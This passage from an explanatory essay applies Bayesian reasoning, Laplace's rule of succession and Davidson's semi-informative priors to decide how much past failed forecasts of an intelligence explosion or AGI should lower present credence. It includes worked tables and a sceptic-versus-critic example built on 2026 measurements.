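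Students did better when the researchers described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked to represent the 20% chance that the letter was somewhere else. Students could more easily see that the locked drawers made up a growing share of those left as the unlocked ones turned out to be empty. In one survey, 18 of 54 students solved this version, but none of the 54 then solved the bus problem. In the intelligence explosion example, the locked drawers correspond to the 40% chance that nothing happens within the century.

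Decades without an intelligence explosion can lower someone's credence that one will ever happen only if they had some doubt to begin with. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Falk and colleagues discuss, Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust makes him more confident that the next one holds it, and no run of empty busts would make him doubt his theory. Someone who is certain that an intelligence explosion will eventually happen is in the same position.

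The result also depends on when the person expected the explosion. In the table, the original total credence is always 60%, but it is spread over the ten decades in three different ways.

| Expectation in 1965 | Each of the first six decades | Each of the last four | Total after six empty decades | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 6% | 6% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| Mostly early | 9% | 1.5% | 13% | 3.3% |
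| Mostly late | 1% | 13.5% | 57% | 14.4% |

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion should leave someone who expected an early one with little belief that it will happen. They should now give the next decade about a third of the chance they once gave the first. If they had expected a late explosion instead, the same sixty years should lower their total credence by only three percentage points.

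Good belongs in the "mostly early" row. Believers today will want to be in the "mostly late" row, and after sixty years it is suspiciously easy to claim that they never expected anything sooner. But some people did expect a long wait, including the largest group in the 1972 survey of computer scientists. Although they were predicting the machine and not the explosion, anyone who thought the explosion needed such a machine had good reason to expect the explosion late.

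### Alarms that sound too easily

The other calculation concerns the forecasters. Suppose that before hearing what anyone else thinks, a reader has a 10% credence that an intelligence explosion is near, meaning within ten years. Well-informed people then raise the alarm, which they would have a 95% chance of doing if an explosion were near. How much the alarm should increase the reader's credence depends on how often such people would raise it when no explosion is near.

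| Chance of an alarm if no explosion is near | Likelihood ratio of the alarm | Credence after an alarm | Credence if nobody raises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 26% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 13% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Today's alarm lifts the credence from 10% to 51% if alarms are rare when no explosion is near, but only to 13% if they sound 70% of the time when none is near. A long record of false alarms can therefore remove most of a new alarm's value as evidence.

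But it can't take the credence below 10%. In the worst case in the table, people are just as likely to raise the alarm whether or not an explosion is near, so the reader's credence returns to 10%. An alarm would count against an explosion only if people were more likely to raise it when none was near, and it is hard to see why they would be.

The false alarm rate in the table is the share of uneventful periods in which someone raised an alarm, and the record of misses does not directly give that number either. Every alarm about an intelligence explosion that has come due was false. That would be true whether people had raised alarms in 6 of the past 60 years, a rate of 10%, or in 42 of them, a rate of 70%. A list of failed forecasts leaves out the years in which nobody made one, so it can't be used to calculate the rate.

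The rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. If one clever person predicting an explosion is enough, there has been an alarm in most decades since I. J. Good's 1965 paper, and another would be very weak evidence. If an alarm requires senior scientists at leading AI companies, famous academics and professional forecasters all to expect an explosion within a few years, alarms have been much rarer. Most of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972, for example, did not expect even human-level AI within twenty years.

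A sceptic can fairly reply that staff at AI companies may have commercial reasons to sound the alarm, which earlier academics did not have. The sceptic can also point out that AI forecasters have tended to give similar answers whatever the state of the technology, since the most common prediction in *How We're Predicting AI* put AI 15 to 25 years away. A forecast that people would make whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

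### How quickly to lose trust in a forecaster

A miss should lower trust in a forecaster more when the forecast was more confident. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Suppose a reader thinks each forecaster's view is as likely to be right as a rival view that puts the chance at practically zero. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the reader's credence in Kokotajlo's view should fall from 50% to at most 33%, and their credence in Erdil's view should fall from 50% to about 44%.

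Alexander applies the same reasoning to his pundit. A listener who thinks the chance of a dictatorship is 0.00001% hears the pundit put it at 90%, trusts both views equally and settles on about 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, the listener should be down to about 0.09%. That is a huge drop, but it only moves the listener back towards the original estimate, and the pundit's mistakes are no reason to go below it.

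In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel similarly argued only against giving Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that many other experts were very concerned about AI. He was right to limit his claim this way, because Yudkowsky's earlier estimates should matter a great deal to someone who believes a number only because he gave it, but a reader who has checked an argument no longer needs to take its author's word for it.

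### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of hits and misses into a probability for the next case. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen every day so far. If s of n past cases were successes, the chance of success in the next one is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule first treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate is never zero.

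Suppose a sceptic has a list of 20 failed forecasts of runaway progress and no successful ones. If the forecasts are independent, the next one has a 1 in 22 chance of coming true, or 4.5%. But if the forecasters read the same books and made the same mistakes, the 20 misses might be worth only three independent ones, which would raise the chance to 1 in 5, or 20%. The seven missed forecasts of an intelligence explosion, or of the machine that would start one, give a chance of 1 in 9 if each counts separately. They came from three people, and counting each person once gives 1 in 5.

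Reducing 20 misses to three may seem drastic, but it takes only a moderate amount of shared error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that many dependent sources can carry no more information than a few independent ones. In the simplest case, n equally accurate sources whose errors all have a correlation of c with one another are worth:

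n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.0 independent sources, and even a million would be worth only 3.3. The formula behind these figures is for numerical estimates, not for forecasts that simply come true or fail, so it is only a rough guide here. But it shows why a longer list of failed forecasts may add very little evidence.

Laplace's rule doesn't depend on what the next forecast predicts, so it gives 1 in 22 for an intelligence explosion by next week and for one by 2100. It also gives a 50% chance to the first forecast ever made, however implausible. The rule shows how much the answer depends on counting misses as independent, but neither 4.5% nor 20% is a serious estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

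### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, who later worked on two of the estimates of r, found similar problems when he applied the rule to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He first counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference as a failed attempt to build it. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

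The problem is that in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. These figures also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. The 91% falls to 83% if an attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for applying the rule to events spread over time.

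Davidson's solution was to choose the chance of success in the first year by looking at comparable projects. A prior is a credence held before taking some piece of evidence into account. He called his priors semi-informative because they use some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works or how good it has become. If the chance in the first year is 1 in N, then in the version he preferred, the chance in the next year after n failures is:

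1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Its estimate starts at 1 in 2 and falls to 1 in 66 after 64 failures. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, and with that value the estimate falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries has little reason to be surprised by 64 years without it.

He based N on several comparisons, all of which he considered weak. He listed 11 major successes of science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures his list left out. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He assumed that only two technological developments had ever transformed work and society on a comparable scale, which suggested an annual chance below 1 in 130. He settled on a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and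 1 in 100 for the first year.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

These figures treat every year as an equally good attempt, although there were far more AI researchers in 2020 than in 1956, and they had much more computing power. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he measured attempts by the growth in research effort, and to 15% when he measured them by the growth in computing power. Combining all three methods and allowing a 10% chance that AGI was impossible, he estimated 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

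Davidson also calculated how much the failures should increase someone's belief that AGI is impossible. For someone who started at 20% and thought that AGI, if possible, had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year, 64 failures raise that belief only to 23%. If the first-year chance was 1 in 10, they raise it to 67%. So the failures are strong evidence against AGI only for people who expected it to arrive quickly.

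Davidson concluded that the failures so far are a good reason to doubt very confident predictions of early AGI, but don't justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. To justify a lower figure, someone would need to have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief could be right, but it is a judgment about how hard the problem is and can't be derived from the record of failure.

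Davidson's figures are now out of date in one respect. He calculated that if there was still no AGI by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left. They also concern when AGI will arrive, and an intelligence explosion might not follow. Most importantly, he deliberately left out all evidence about the abilities of AI systems, and intended the result as a starting point for someone who would then consider it.

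### When direct evidence replaces the record

A track record stops being useful once better evidence is available. Davidson gives the example of predicting when the next iPhone will come out. Past gaps between models are a reasonable guide until Apple announces the date. Likewise, someone who can see flames in the kitchen doesn't need to know how often the smoke alarm has gone off by mistake.

The record of false alarms no longer matters for some claims about AI. Anthropic can count its code to find out whether AI systems write most of it, so it makes no difference how many people wrongly predicted automatic programming in the past. But an intelligence explosion within ten years is a prediction, and no measurement taken in 2026 can settle it. Forecasters still have to infer the future from the measurement, and past forecasters often made mistakes in that inference.

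According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought he had evidence for that date. He pointed out that machines could already produce any DNA sequence, and that probes could position single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. He wrote that "the news just keeps on piling up". He also remembered a graph in which the smallest objects people could manipulate shrank to the size of atoms in about 2035, but he thought recent advances were ahead of that trend.

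The instruments Yudkowsky described were real, but he mistakenly treated them as a measure of how close nanotechnology was. They showed only that people had taken some of the necessary steps. Forecasters who use METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed could be making a similar mistake. Their evidence is more relevant than his was in 1999, because it concerns the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. But it doesn't show whether the faster progress will lead to still faster progress.

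The calculation can include this uncertainty. Suppose again that a reader starts with a 10% credence that an explosion is near, and that there is a 90% chance of seeing measurements like those of 2026 if one is. If there is only a 10% chance of seeing them if one isn't, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the credence rises to 50%. But if research often speeds up for a while and then slows down again, that chance might be 60% instead of 10%. The ratio is then 1.5, and the credence rises only to 14%.

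The record of misses thus still has an indirect effect. Impressive evidence has often turned up when nothing dramatic was about to happen, which supports a figure closer to 60% than to 10%. The record would matter less as the measurements tracked the explosion itself more directly. If progress sped up several times in a row, with no extra chips or staff to explain it, the reader would have much less need to consider how Yudkowsky had interpreted atomic probes.

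Several forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026 because of METR's report. A reader who has already taken the report into account should not raise their credence again just because those forecasters are alarmed. That would count the same evidence twice, unless the forecasters know something the report left out.

### A sceptic and a critic assign numbers

Disagreements about AI can be far wider than these updates could explain. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. Moving from 20% to 0.12% would take evidence about 200 times as probable if there is no catastrophe as if there is one. In the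 ten-decade example, sixty years without an explosion were only 2.5 times as probable if none was coming within the century as if one was.

That study was about catastrophe, not an intelligence explosion, and a person could expect either one without the other. Some of the gap was about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some of the sceptics thought there was a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. But the size of the gap suggests that people with such different views began with very different estimates or interpret the evidence very differently.

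Suppose a sceptic of an intelligence explosion and a critic of the argument from false alarms, both careful, estimate the chance of an explosion within ten years. Both starting estimates already allow for the decades without one. The sceptic starts at 5%, believing that a shortage of chips for experiments would probably stop progress from accelerating. The critic thinks this obstacle is smaller and starts at 15%.

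They then consider today's alarm, counting only what the forecasters know beyond the published measurements. The sceptic thinks people would be just as likely to raise it if no explosion were near, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The critic admits that alarms are common and uses the 70% false alarm rate from the earlier table, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. Finally, the sceptic gives the 2026 measurements a ratio of 1.5 and the critic gives them 9, for the reasons already described.

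| Input | Sceptic | Critic | Sceptic's result after adopting only this input from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 5% | 15% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio of today's alarm | 1 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of the 2026 measurements | 1.5 | 9 | 32% |
| Final credence | 7% | 68% | |

These inputs are all invented, and different ones would give different results. But reasonable people could defend them, and they lead to 7% and 68%.

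Lists of failed forecasts are mostly about the reliability of alarms, which makes the least difference to the estimate. If the sceptic accepted the critic's view of that reliability, the sceptic's estimate would rise only from 7% to 10%. Accepting the critic's starting credence instead would raise it to 21%, and accepting the critic's reading of the measurements would raise it to 32%. The effect of the measurements is just as strong in the other direction. If the critic adopted only the sceptic's reading of them, the critic's estimate would fall from 68% to 26%.

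They therefore disagree mainly about how often AI research would speed up as much as it has in 2026 without an explosion following. Another hundred failed forecasts from the last century would hardly help them settle it. They would learn more by watching whether the speed-up at Anthropic grows, holds steady or fades, and by testing how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.
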